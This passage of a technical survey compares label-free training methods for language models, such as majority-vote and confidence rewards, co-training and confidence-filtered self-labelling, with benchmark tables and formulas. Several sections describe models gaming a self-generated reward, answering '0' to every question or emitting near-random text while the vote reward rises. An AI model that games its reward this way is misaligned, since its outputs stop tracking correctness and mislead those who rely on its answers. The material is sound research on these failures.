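| 5 | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Vote is right | 68% | 32% |

When there are two possible answers, a majority vote is more accurate than a single sample if the model is right more than half the time, and less accurate if it is right less than half the time. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) show in *Co-RL* that, with two possible answers and an odd number of samples, the expected GRPO update always favours the answer whose probability is above one half. Training therefore pushes accuracy towards 100% on a question the model gets right 51% of the time, and towards zero on one it gets right 49% of the time.

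The tipping point can be much lower when there are many possible answers. If a model gives the right number 30% of the time and each of ten wrong numbers 7% of the time, the right number will nearly always be the most common answer in a large enough sample. Voting suits maths partly because careless errors lead to many different wrong answers, though a tempting mistake, such as $40 in the shirt example, leads to the same one repeatedly.

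### Scores against training on true answers

For Co-RL, Yang and colleagues trained four models on the harder problems in MATH, with 12 samples per question, and scored them on MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems. The Llama models are chat models, and the Qwen models had no instruction training.

| Reward | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
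| None (starting model) | 55.8% | 43.8% | 58.6% | 49.6% |
| True answers | 64.6% | 53.8% | 76.8% | 53.2% |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 66.4% | 50.2% | 74.4% | 51.0% |
| Negative entropy (RENT) | 62.8% | 45.2% | 74.0% | 48.2% |
| Distance from uniform (Intuitor) | 64.2% | 40.8% | 72.6% | 45.8% |

Majority voting raised every model's score to within four points of the score from training on true answers. Confidence rewards did nearly as well on the Qwen models, but Intuitor lowered the scores of both Llama models and RENT lowered the score of one. On the smallest Qwen model, voting beat training on true answers by nine problems.

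These scores may come from before the vote-trained models deteriorated. Yang and colleagues report that, at the end of training, their method led TTRL on MATH-500 by about 22 percentage points for the two larger models, compared with 2.0 and 4.6 points in their main results.

Shafayat and colleagues found a similar early match when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra pretraining on maths, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. When the model was trained on 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older competition problems, its peak accuracy with SRT matched its peak with true answers and was about double its starting accuracy. When it was trained on DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, SRT reached about 75% of the final performance of training on true answers. Its performance declined after 400 to 600 steps, while the run with true answers continued to improve.

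Training with majority-vote rewards can also improve a model's single answers more than its majority vote. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with rewards based on either majority votes or true answers. Single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 percentage points with vote rewards and 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote rewards and to 84.5% with true answers. The vote-trained model mostly learned to give, on its first attempt, the answer it already gave most often.

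### From the most common answer to one answer for everything

He and colleagues prove a convergence result for majority votes. If the vote stays fixed and training runs until it has fully balanced the reward against a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from the current model, the probability $p$ of the majority answer becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

This multiplies the odds of that answer, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. In the shirt question, $40 starts at a probability of 0.45, which rises to 0.69, 0.86 and 0.94 over three rounds with $\beta = 1$. With more rounds, the model approaches always answering $40. The solutions that reach $40 keep the same probabilities relative to one another as in the starting model, so the reward does not favour better reasoning among them.

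The theorem assumes that the most common answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. The first assumption is reasonable when there are many samples and the answer has a clear lead. The second does not guarantee that the probability approaches 1, because it can keep rising and still level off at 0.8. The geometric rate of convergence that He and colleagues state, $e^{-1/\beta}$, applies to the fully optimized update, whereas actual training takes one small step before the next vote.

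He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward based on the average log-probability of the tokens. On 22 problems, training only made the model more certain of its initial answer, whether right or wrong, and on the other three the answer flipped.

The theorem treats each question separately, so it predicts a model that always gives the same answer to a given question but still answers different questions differently. Long training runs can remove even that variation. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a policy that gives an identical response to every input earns the highest possible vote reward. When their model's accuracy fell, the vote reward and the model's distance from its starting point both jumped. Its outputs were then near-random tokens followed by a fixed final answer that hardly depended on the question.

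In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. Accuracy rose, then collapsed after about 500 steps, and by step 846 the model answered 0 regardless of the question. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water to reach a given concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 g, then wrote 0 as its final answer. On a question about a wheel's maximum speed, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both solutions earned the full reward because all the samples agreed on the final answer.

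The model can get stuck on one answer because all questions share the same parameters. When 0 wins the vote on one question, the update makes 0 more probable as a final answer on other questions too, so it wins more votes. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues formally that this feedback leads a model trained with GRPO to give the same answer whatever the input. Once all the samples have 0 as their final answer, the GRPO update is zero, so the reward can't move the model off that answer.

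### How far the rewards scale

He and colleagues call this process sharpening, meaning that training amplifies preferences the model already has. They argue that every reward in this family sharpens the model, and that sharpening helps only when the model's confidence correlates with correctness. To find out how long sharpening helps, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five different rewards, tuning the settings separately for each.

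Training with majority-vote rewards at first matched or beat training with true answers on three competition benchmarks. Accuracy then fell while the vote reward kept rising. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of samples, but accuracy eventually declined in almost every setting. With the most stable combination, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

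Voting and Intuitor's reward declined most slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short responses, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one. The two entropy-based rewards produced repetitive text, because repeated tokens are easy to predict and lower the average entropy.

When He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, the model did not collapse, but it did with 512 or more. They suggest that with a small set the model makes narrow adjustments for a few problems without changing its general behaviour. GRPO would also help prevent collapse, because votes on a small set soon become unanimous, which stops the updates.

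In a harsher test, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems selected so that its majority answer was wrong on almost all of them. Accuracy on two competition benchmarks still rose. In another experiment, they trained on six problems where the top-rewarded sample was mostly wrong, and the model learned to answer two unseen problems correctly. But those two were unusually favourable cases, since they were among the three whose answers had flipped in the earlier test, both from wrong to right. The first result is more informative, because if training on wrong answers improves test scores, some of the gain must come from something other than correct labels, perhaps a tidier answer format or generally more confident reasoning.

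He and colleagues also measured when each model collapses. They define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which reward accuracy, the share of vote rewards that match the rewards true answers would give, drops below 1%. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training on true answers. The measurement needed about 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on true answers. He and colleagues say it requires no true answers, but their definition of reward accuracy does. Someone without labels would need a proxy, such as a sudden jump in the vote reward.

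How soon a model collapses depends heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, collapsed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. Related models that had been fine-tuned on supervised examples lasted longer, and the Qwen one did not collapse during the run. This is a problem for unsupervised elicitation, which starts from base models.

### When weak supervision is enough

Rahman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about starting points with a different method. They trained Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles, using very few examples, wrong labels or self-generated rewards as weak supervision.

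In the experiments with wrong labels, the true answers to some training questions were replaced with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced. Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse when 50% or more were replaced.

Replacing every label with a self-generated reward was much less successful. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra maths pretraining, improved with majority votes. Intuitor's reward led to collapse in every setting, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 200 steps on maths. He and colleagues, by contrast, found Intuitor's reward to be among the most stable. This may be because they tuned the training settings for each reward, while Rahman and colleagues kept most settings fixed. The two studies also used different models and data.

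The results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct are also inconsistent. It got worse at maths with vote rewards in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, but its MATH-500 score rose by 6.4 points in those by Yang and colleagues. The two teams used different training problems and perhaps measured accuracy at different points.

Rahman and colleagues trace failure to how quickly the training reward reaches its ceiling. With eight training problems and true answers as rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached the ceiling in 302 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached it in 55 steps and gained 10.8. The Llama model wrote more varied solutions, so lack of variety does not explain its smaller gain. Its reasoning more often failed to support its final answer, according to OpenAI's o3, which served as judge. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the Llama model was memorizing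 answers.

Their remedy is to prepare the model before reinforcement learning. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on written reasoning for 43,500 maths problems, vote rewards produced modest gains. The gains were much larger when they first pretrained the model on another 52 billion tokens of maths text, but this extra pretraining did not help with vote rewards when the fine-tuning examples contained only final solutions. The extra pretraining uses no labels, but the team kept only reasoning examples with correct final answers, which requires labels, so a fully unsupervised method cannot use this remedy.

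### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that votes cannot be understood by looking at one question at a time. TTRL raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. Sharpening each question's most common answer could not by itself have raised majority-vote accuracy that much, so something learned on one question must have helped on others.

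A training step adds up the updates from a batch of questions and applies the total to shared parameters. On the Qwen3 models, with 64 to 128 questions per batch, a question's own update accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that question, so a wrong vote barely affects the output on its own question. The harm from wrong votes depends on whether their errors point in the same direction. If they don't, they mostly cancel, while the correct updates reinforce one another.

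Wilson and colleagues split the vote-based update into a part along the update that true answers would give and a part at right angles to it. The first part can only make the step longer or shorter. The second changes its direction, and its length relative to the true-answer update is $R$:

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\,\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

$B$ is the number of questions in the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of those questions whose majority answer is wrong. $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and the true-answer updates. $\rho_e$ measures how much the errors point in the same direction across questions, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the true-answer updates.

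As an illustration, let 30% of votes be wrong, the two typical sizes be equal and $\rho_g$ be 0.02, close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. Then $R$ is:

| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Shared errors ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Larger batches remove the effect of unrelated errors but not of shared ones.

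To test this, the team calculated the updates that different rewards would produce from the same Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses. They estimated the cosine between each expected update and the update from true answers. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and a negative value means the update points away from the true one.

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with true answers |
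|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True answers, 20% of rewards flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers, 20% flipped according to response length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True answers, 30% flipped according to response length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Reward model | – | 0.982 |
| Intuitor | – | 0.902 |

The value above 1 is sampling error. The same number of wrong rewards had very different effects depending on whether the errors followed a common rule. Majority-vote errors were about as unrelated to one another as errors from a random reward. Intuitor's deviation was larger because it favours confident-looking text on every question. The majority-vote result held on four other Qwen and Llama models.

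These measurements omit questions on which all 16 samples were right or all were wrong, because rewards based on the true answers then give no update to compare with. This left 164 of 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base. On a question the model always gets wrong, the majority vote can still push it towards its most common mistake, and the cosine doesn't include this effect. Human labels are scarcest for hard questions, so the omission matters for unsupervised elicitation.

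The agreement also holds only within each step. Training on true answers still ended ahead, and doubling the batch for vote-based training did not close the gap. Wilson and colleagues found that vote errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They ran the training for only 20 steps and do not explain the later stage, when the vote-trained model's entropy rises sharply. Their result therefore fits with the early gains that other studies found, but it does not rule out collapse in longer runs, such as that of Llama-3.1-8B by step 40 or Qwen2.5-3B after about 500 steps.

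Researchers disagree about whether to repeat questions during training. Wilson and colleagues expect repetition to make errors build up, and recommend new and varied questions. Shafayat and colleagues support this view with their finding that training on MATH collapsed after more than two passes. But He and colleagues found that repeating 32 problems for 600 steps was safe, while a larger and more varied set led to collapse. No experiment so far has varied the number of questions and the number of repetitions separately.

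### Random rewards and contamination

A reward unrelated to correctness can also raise scores. Rahman and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, as showing that training on random or incorrect rewards sometimes works as well as training on true answers, and that methods that work on one model family often fail on others. Wilson and colleagues cite it for gains on Qwen models and acknowledge this as a limitation of their own training runs, which all used a Qwen model.

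Contamination is one possible reason. If a benchmark's problems were in the text a model learned from, the model may already know the answers, and any training that makes it write in the right style could bring them out. This is successful elicitation in one sense, but good results on published maths problems would then not suggest that the method works on questions nobody has answered. Wilson and colleagues checked for overlap between their reinforcement learning problems and the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, and found one exact copy and two close matches. That check does not cover the pretraining data, where contamination would matter most.

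The effect of random rewards is surprising because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a reward with no information produces an update of zero on average. Wilson and colleagues confirmed by calculation that the expected direction of this update has almost nothing in common with the direction that true answers give. Clipping, a safeguard that limits how much each update can change a response's probability, may be part of the explanation. Rahman and colleagues note that clipping can introduce a bias, but their setup largely avoids it by making one update per batch of samples.

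Random rewards do not always help. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses a program that checks formal proofs to confirm the majority answer before rewarding it. When the check was inconclusive, rewarding a random answer gave scores 4.1 points lower on average than giving no reward. Rewarding the unconfirmed majority answer in those cases did worse than plain majority voting, and the researchers say it sped up collapse.

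The Qwen scores for vote and confidence rewards are therefore hard to interpret without a random-reward run on the same model. Voting produced smaller gains on the Llama models (6.4 and 1.4 points on MATH-500), where the confidence rewards mostly failed, but the gains are less open to this objection.

### Repairs

The fixes proposed so far try to separate the model's reward from its own answers. Yang and colleagues describe two ways that Co-rewarding does this. One takes the reward from the model's answers to a paraphrase of the question, and the other takes it from a slowly updated copy of the model. In both, the reward still comes from the same model or a close copy of it.

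Co-RL trains two models at once, rewarding each for matching the other's majority answer. Yang and colleagues prove that, with two possible answers and equal learning rates, both models converge on the right answer if their initial probabilities of giving it add up to more than one. In their example, model A is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and model B's accuracies are reversed. Each model would end up right on half of the questions if trained on its own votes, but on all of them if the two were trained together.

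The theorem also implies that pairing can make a model worse. If A is right 70% of the time on a question and B 20%, the probabilities add up to 0.9, which is below 1, so both models converge on the wrong answer. Trained alone, A would have converged on the right one. Pairing helps only when the stronger model's margin above 50% is larger than the weaker model's shortfall below it.

In practice, Co-RL did well. The next table shows average scores on seven maths, code and science benchmarks after training on maths alone. "Co-RL+" pairs models from different families and gives one of them paraphrased questions.

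| Model | Start | True answers | TTRL | Co-rewarding | Co-RL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42.1% | 47.4% | 47.3% | 45.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 38.7% | 43.0% | 43.1% | 41.8% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.4% | 57.9% | 54.9% | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.7% | 47.1% | 46.1% | 46.6% | 47.7% |

Co-RL+ beat TTRL by 0.8 to 3.4 points on every model, and slightly beat rewards based on true answers. Co-rewarding beat TTRL only on the two larger models. The gain over TTRL was larger when the two paired models agreed less often. Co-RL also stayed stable during a run in which TTRL collapsed, though it might not have in a longer run.

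As a baseline for ICM, however, Co-RL+ brings in outside supervision. Each Qwen model learned from a Llama chat model trained on human-labelled data, and DeepSeek-R1, another trained assistant, wrote the paraphrases. A stricter baseline would pair two copies of one base model. Yang and colleagues found that pairs from the same model family beat TTRL on average but did worse than pairs from different families.

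*Don't Peek at the Answer* keeps the single model and the vote but blocks the part of the update that acts on the final answer's tokens, so the reward can change only the reasoning before them. This targets failures like the sucrose question, where the reasoning was right but the final answer was 0. According to its proof, blocking this part of the update removes the drift towards one answer for all questions. The vote can still be wrong, so the model could still learn reasoning that leads to the wrong majority answer on a particular question.

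In JURY-RL, a proof checker, rather than the majority vote, decides which answers to reward. During training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the number of different answers per problem stayed high throughout with JURY-RL, but soon fell to one with majority voting. A proof checker gives a reliable signal from outside the model, but it works only on problems that can be stated formally.

### Votes on answers and votes on labels

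Majority voting needs answers that a program can compare. Numbers are easy, and a simple rule can match "1/2" with "0.5". But two helpful replies to the same user may share no sentences, so there is no obvious way to count them as votes for the same answer. He and colleagues note this limit and list a variant that groups responses by meaning, though deciding which responses belong together is then the difficult step.

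ICM labels solutions that are already written, whereas a majority-vote method would have the model solve each problem many times. That method could produce the same kind of true-or-false labels by marking a solution true if its final answer matches the most common one. This takes many more samples than ICM, but it draws on the model's ability to solve the problem, which ICM uses only indirectly.

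On tasks with only two labels, such as choosing the better of two replies, rewarding the majority answer can amount to training the model on its own zero-shot labels. If the model answers without reasoning first and gives "True" a probability of 0.62, "True" will win almost any large vote. Voting adds information only if the model reasons in writing first, since different lines of reasoning can lead to different labels. With two labels, voting also favors the correct one only if the model gives it more than half the time, because all wrong answers fall on the same label.

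Confidence rewards don't require comparable answers, so they apply to open-ended text. On a one-word label, though, they give GRPO almost no training signal. Both formulas score the model's probabilities for the next word before one is sampled, so the samples "True" and "False" get the same reward for that word, and subtracting the group average leaves zero.

Each majority vote also covers only one question, while mutual predictability links the labels of different questions. The analysis by Wilson and colleagues suggests that reinforcement learning partly restores this link through the shared parameters, because patterns common to many questions survive in the total update and isolated errors cancel. A mistake repeated across many questions would also survive, just as a coherent but wrong rule can score well in ICM's search.

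## Self-training on the model's most confident labels

A confidence reward gives almost no training signal when the answer is a single word, but the model's confidence can still be used to choose which labels to train on. Confidence filtering keeps only the self-generated labels to which the model gives the highest probability. It uses no search, judge or reinforcement learning, so it is one of the baselines for ICM that need the least compute.

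### How many labels to keep

Starting from a base model, the procedure is:

1. Label every example zero-shot and record the probability of each label.
2. Rank the labels by probability.
3. Keep the labels above a threshold such as 0.95, or a fixed number for each class (each possible label), such as the 64 most confident "True" labels and the 64 most confident "False" labels.
4. Fine-tune the model on the kept labels, or put them in a prompt as examples.
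5. Relabel all the examples with the updated model and return to step 2.

A stricter threshold keeps fewer labels but should keep more accurate ones. Suppose a model labels 1,000 statements as true or false:

| Threshold | Labels kept | Wrong labels among them | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| 0.80 | 500 | 55 | 89% |
| 0.65 | 800 | 145 | 82% |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 235 | 76.5% |

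The strictest threshold removes nearly all the errors, but it leaves 200 examples, most of them probably already easy for the model. The best threshold depends on how much label errors hurt training and how much extra data helps.

The table is based on the assumption that more confident labels are more often correct. If confidence and correctness were unrelated, about 76.5% of the labels would be right at every threshold, and filtering would only discard data without improving accuracy. If the model were most confident about popular misconceptions, filtering would make the remaining labels less accurate.

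### From image labels to written reasoning

Self-training is much older than language models. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, cite work on it from 1965, and credit D.-H. Lee's *Pseudo-Label*, a 2013 workshop paper, with the version that turns predictions into definite labels and keeps those above a threshold. Its loss on $N$ unlabelled examples is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[q_i(\hat{y}_i) \ge \tau\big]\cdot\big(-\log q_i(\hat{y}_i)\big)$$

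where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's most probable label for example $i$, $q_i(\hat{y}_i)$ is its probability and $\tau$ is the threshold. A label with a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the sum if the threshold is 0.75 and nothing if it is 0.95. The loss falls as the model becomes surer of the label it already prefers, so pseudo-labelling on its own is another form of sharpening.

FixMatch, a method for classifying images, combines pseudo-labelling with image distortion. The model labels a lightly altered copy of each image, such as a flipped one. If the label's probability is at least 0.95, the model trains to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. Sohn and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with 250 human-labelled images and the rest unlabelled. The error rate was about 5%, compared with about 50% for pseudo-labelling alone. When they trained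 on lightly altered copies instead of distorted ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to chance.

The threshold mattered less than the distortion. The table shows its effect on one set of 250 labels, with the middle columns measured at the end of training:

| Threshold | Images kept | Wrong labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
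| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of the labels matters more than their quantity. Error rose at a threshold of 0.99, which may mean there is a limit to this, but the rise is smaller than the usual variation between different sets of 250 labels (0.33 points). They also used a threshold of 0.7 on ImageNet, a larger image collection, so 0.95 is not a universal setting, and there is no sound way to tune the threshold without labels.

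The thesis *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes self-training as ordinarily beginning with a teacher model trained on human labels. In unsupervised elicitation, the base model's zero-shot labels must replace this teacher, and a poor start can make training fail. With only one labelled image per class, FixMatch reached a median accuracy of 78% when those images were highly typical of their classes and 10% when they were outliers.

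Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, applied the idea to written reasoning, measuring confidence by vote share. They had PaLM 540B, a base model from Google, write 32 solutions to each training question and kept every solution that reached the majority answer. They turned each one into four training examples, with and without the written reasoning and with and without worked examples in the prompt.

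This filter has no minimum vote share. A question whose majority answer appears 30 times supplies 120 training examples, while one whose majority answer appears five times supplies 20. Confidence therefore works as a weight, and a wrong majority answer stays in the data, though usually with less influence.

On GSM8K, training raised the accuracy of a single solution from 56.5% to 73.5%, nearly the 74.4% that a vote over many solutions had reached before training. It raised the vote's accuracy to 82.1% on GSM8K and by 1.1 to 4.8 points on five other benchmarks. Huang and colleagues' main ablations do not include training on all 32 solutions without the filter, so they do not show how much of the gain came from filtering.

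When Huang and colleagues trained only on direct answers, single-solution accuracy rose 5 points to 61.6%, compared with 17 points when the training data included written reasoning. ICM's labels are single words, so filtering them by confidence probably would not match the 17-point gain.

People wrote the worked examples in the prompts, which is a small amount of outside supervision. This supervision may be unnecessary, because in a separate test with voting but no fine-tuning, the model scored 74.2% with examples it had written itself and 74.4% with the human-written ones.

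### When filtering does not help

*StreamHear* (2026) compared several confidence cut-offs in speech recognition. A teacher model already adapted to the subject matter transcribed unlabelled recordings, and a smaller model trained on the most confident 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the transcripts. Training on more transcripts always worked better. On the Earnings-21 test recordings, the word error rate fell from 6.92% with the most confident 25% to 6.63% with all of them.

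The teacher's least confident transcripts were evidently still good enough to learn from. A transcript with one wrong word is also still mostly right, whereas an incorrect "True" label is entirely wrong, so filtering probably matters more for ICM's labels.

Filtering can also fail to remove harmful errors. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) tests self-training on a small vision-language model already fine-tuned on labelled examples. The model wrote seven chains of reasoning per question. The researchers fine-tuned it on the consensus among answers with a confidence above 0.5, then repeated the process. Accuracy fell, and they suspect this was because the seven chains were nearly identical, so their agreement reflected the model's biases and was weak evidence that the answer was correct.

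Another kind of filter compares answers to the same prompt and never discards the prompt. One method in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* samples three completions and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token, so even a question the model is very unsure about gets a label. A stricter method from the same study keeps an example only if the model's answer to the standard prompt agrees with its answer in at least one other format. This can catch answers that depend on the wording, but not a mistake that the model makes in every format.

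*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a separate classifier to pick out correct reasoning instead of using the model's own confidence, on the grounds that this confidence can be unstable and too high. The classifier learns from a small number of labels, so this method is not an unsupervised baseline.

### Confident errors that grow

Training on a wrong label makes the model more confident in it, a problem that researchers call confirmation bias. Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.75, and the model gives "true" a probability of 0.80 for the claim that shaving makes hair grow back thicker, a common misconception. The label enters the training set, and fine-tuning raises its probability to 0.95. In the next round it is among the model's most confident labels, though the model has seen no new evidence. The label "true" for the claim that waxing thickens hair may now pass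 the threshold too. The correct label for the claim that hair does not keep growing after death has a probability of 0.60, so it never enters the training set.

A fixed threshold also lets through more labels as training goes on. Sohn and colleagues note that few images pass 0.95 early in training, but 98% do by the end. They see this as a useful progression from easy examples to hard ones. But sharpening also raises confidence in wrong labels, so keeping a larger share of labels does not show that the labels are improving.

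Huang and colleagues labelled their data once, using the model before it was trained, so training could not affect the labels by making the model more confident. Shafayat and colleagues observe that earlier work of this kind typically stopped after one or a few rounds. Its good results are therefore weak evidence of what happens over many rounds.

One safeguard is to relabel each example with a model that has not trained on it, as the scalable variant of ICM does by splitting the data into folds. The label for the shaving claim then can't directly reinforce itself, but the label for the waxing claim in another fold can still reinforce it. The safeguard therefore works better against isolated mistakes than against a shared misconception.

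### How well confidence tracks correctness

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A low error does not guarantee that filtering labels by confidence will help. If a model gives every label a probability of 0.9 and 90% of them are right, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong labels.

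This also explains why calibration can look better than it is on easy benchmarks, where models are both highly confident and usually right. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared methods across 36 model-dataset combinations. The calibration error of existing unsupervised methods rose substantially as accuracy fell. One of the study's proposed corrections improved calibration but separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the original token probabilities did. This correction could change how many labels pass a threshold, but it would not help a filter that only ranks labels by confidence.

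Those were reasoning models, which have had a lot of training beyond text prediction. Base models may be better calibrated. Bai and colleagues found their base model's judgements fairly well calibrated, and Huang and colleagues reported the same of PaLM's vote shares on GSM8K training questions. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses signals from a base model to estimate how confident a model further trained from it should be in its answers. One variant converts the trained model's last-layer activations into an approximation of the base model's and reads the confidence from those. On five datasets and three model families, BaseCal cut calibration error by an average of 42.90% compared with the best unsupervised alternatives.

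That result suggests that further training damages a signal the base model had. Self-training is also further training, so it may be safer to take the confidence scores from the original base model in every round, though the paper did not test this.

The most direct evidence on base models that label statements is less encouraging. Shrivastava and colleagues looked at the quarter of zero-shot labels in which Llama 3.1 was most confident. These labels were significantly more accurate than average on TruthfulQA, but only slightly more accurate on GSM8K and Alpaca, so filtering by confidence can't do much on those two datasets.

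The two findings on GSM8K don't necessarily conflict. PaLM solved each problem 32 times, and its confidence came from comparing the answers. Llama's confidence was the probability of a single word after reading someone else's solution, without being able to work through the problem first. Llama also had only 8 billion parameters, compared with PaLM's 540 billion. A filter based on repeated solutions may therefore be much stronger than one based on a one-word verdict, though it takes more computation.

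### The hidden assumption in a class quota

To select labels by confidence, Shrivastava and colleagues kept the 64 most confident "True" labels and the 64 most confident "False" labels from 512 examples. Taking equal numbers stops the model from learning to give the same answer every time, but it rests on the assumption that both classes have at least 64 members.

Canavan and colleagues point out that real data often break this assumption. Most of the code that someone screens for malicious behaviour will be harmless, for instance. Suppose that 1% of the 512 examples are truly false. That is about five, so at least 59 of the 64 "False" labels must be wrong, however good the model is. The next table gives the best possible result, in which the model ranks every example perfectly:

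| Truly false examples | Number among 512 | Fewest wrong "False" labels | Best accuracy of all 128 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 256 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 51 | 13 | 90% |
| 5% | 26 | 38 | 70% |
| 1% | 5 | 59 | 54% |

In the last row, marking every example "True" would be 99% accurate. The quota forces errors when fewer than 12.5% of the examples are false.

The damage may be smaller than we would expect from the 54% figure. With perfect ranking, the 59 wrongly labelled examples are the most suspicious-looking of the harmless ones, so the labels still separate more suspicious examples from less suspicious ones. A model trained on them might rank new examples fairly well while marking far too many as false. An imperfect ranking would reduce this benefit.

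Without the quota, rare classes can end up with too few labels. *DialogGraph-LLM* (2025), on recognizing what speakers in recorded dialogues want, notes that labels for rare classes seldom pass a high fixed threshold. Its method tracks the model's average confidence and the share of examples the model assigns to each class, then sets a lower threshold for the rarer classes. These shares come from the model's own predictions, so if the model tends to answer "True", they will reflect that bias.

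FixMatch can correct its predictions using the class proportions in its human-labelled examples. With 400 labelled images from the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, this lowered the error rate from 49.95% to 40.14%. Unsupervised elicitation has no labelled examples to supply the proportions, and Canavan and colleagues' rules for a fair test forbid using them in training. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) also uses no human labels. It selects a class-balanced set of images by the gap between the model's scores for its top two classes, then gradually enlarges the set. Starting small limits early errors, but balanced selection still assumes that every class has enough examples.

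Comparison tasks such as Alpaca avoid the problem. Each statement is paired with its opposite, so half are true, and an equal quota of true and false labels is safe.

### Discarding doubtful examples or inferring their labels

A filter and ICM treat uncertain examples differently. Suppose the base model gives "True" a probability of 0.52 for a solution to a maths problem. The filter drops the solution, at least until a later round makes the model more confident. ICM puts the other labelled solutions in the prompt, which might raise the probability to 0.85. A filter can also apply ICM's consistency rule, but it can use other labels this way only if it puts the ones it has kept in the prompt as examples.

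ICM does some filtering already, because a label with a probability near 0.5 lowers ICM's score so much that the search will usually reject it. Shrivastava and colleagues suggested that this might lead ICM to label easy questions before hard ones. That would give ICM part of the benefit of a confidence filter. They added confident selection to their simpler bootstrapping method for this reason.

The filter should do best when:

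- unlabelled examples are plentiful, so discarding most of them costs little
- the classes are roughly balanced, or balanced by construction
- the examples have no logical links to one another
- the rule that settles the easy examples also settles the hard ones

TruthfulQA meets the condition on confidence better than GSM8K or Alpaca, but its answers come in linked groups, so filtering without consistency repair would waste information.

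ICM should have the advantage on a small dataset with several candidate answers to each question, where one clear label can settle the others. It should also do better when most of the model's probabilities are close to 0.5, because their ranking is then mostly noise. It should do better again when easy and hard examples differ in kind. In a set of paired replies, for example, the model may be confident mostly when one reply is rude or nonsensical, and doubtful when it has to choose between a cautious reply and a more useful one. A model trained only on the confident labels may never learn to make the second kind of choice. ICM can help there only if the other labels carry some information about such choices, and otherwise it adds guesses that a filter would have left out.

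Neither method looks promising when 1% of the examples are false and there are no logical links between examples. Without a quota, the filter would keep almost only "True" labels. Under ICM, the most predictable labelling would probably be "True" for every example, which would be 99% accurate but miss all five false examples.

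## Simple self-labelling methods against internal coherence maximization

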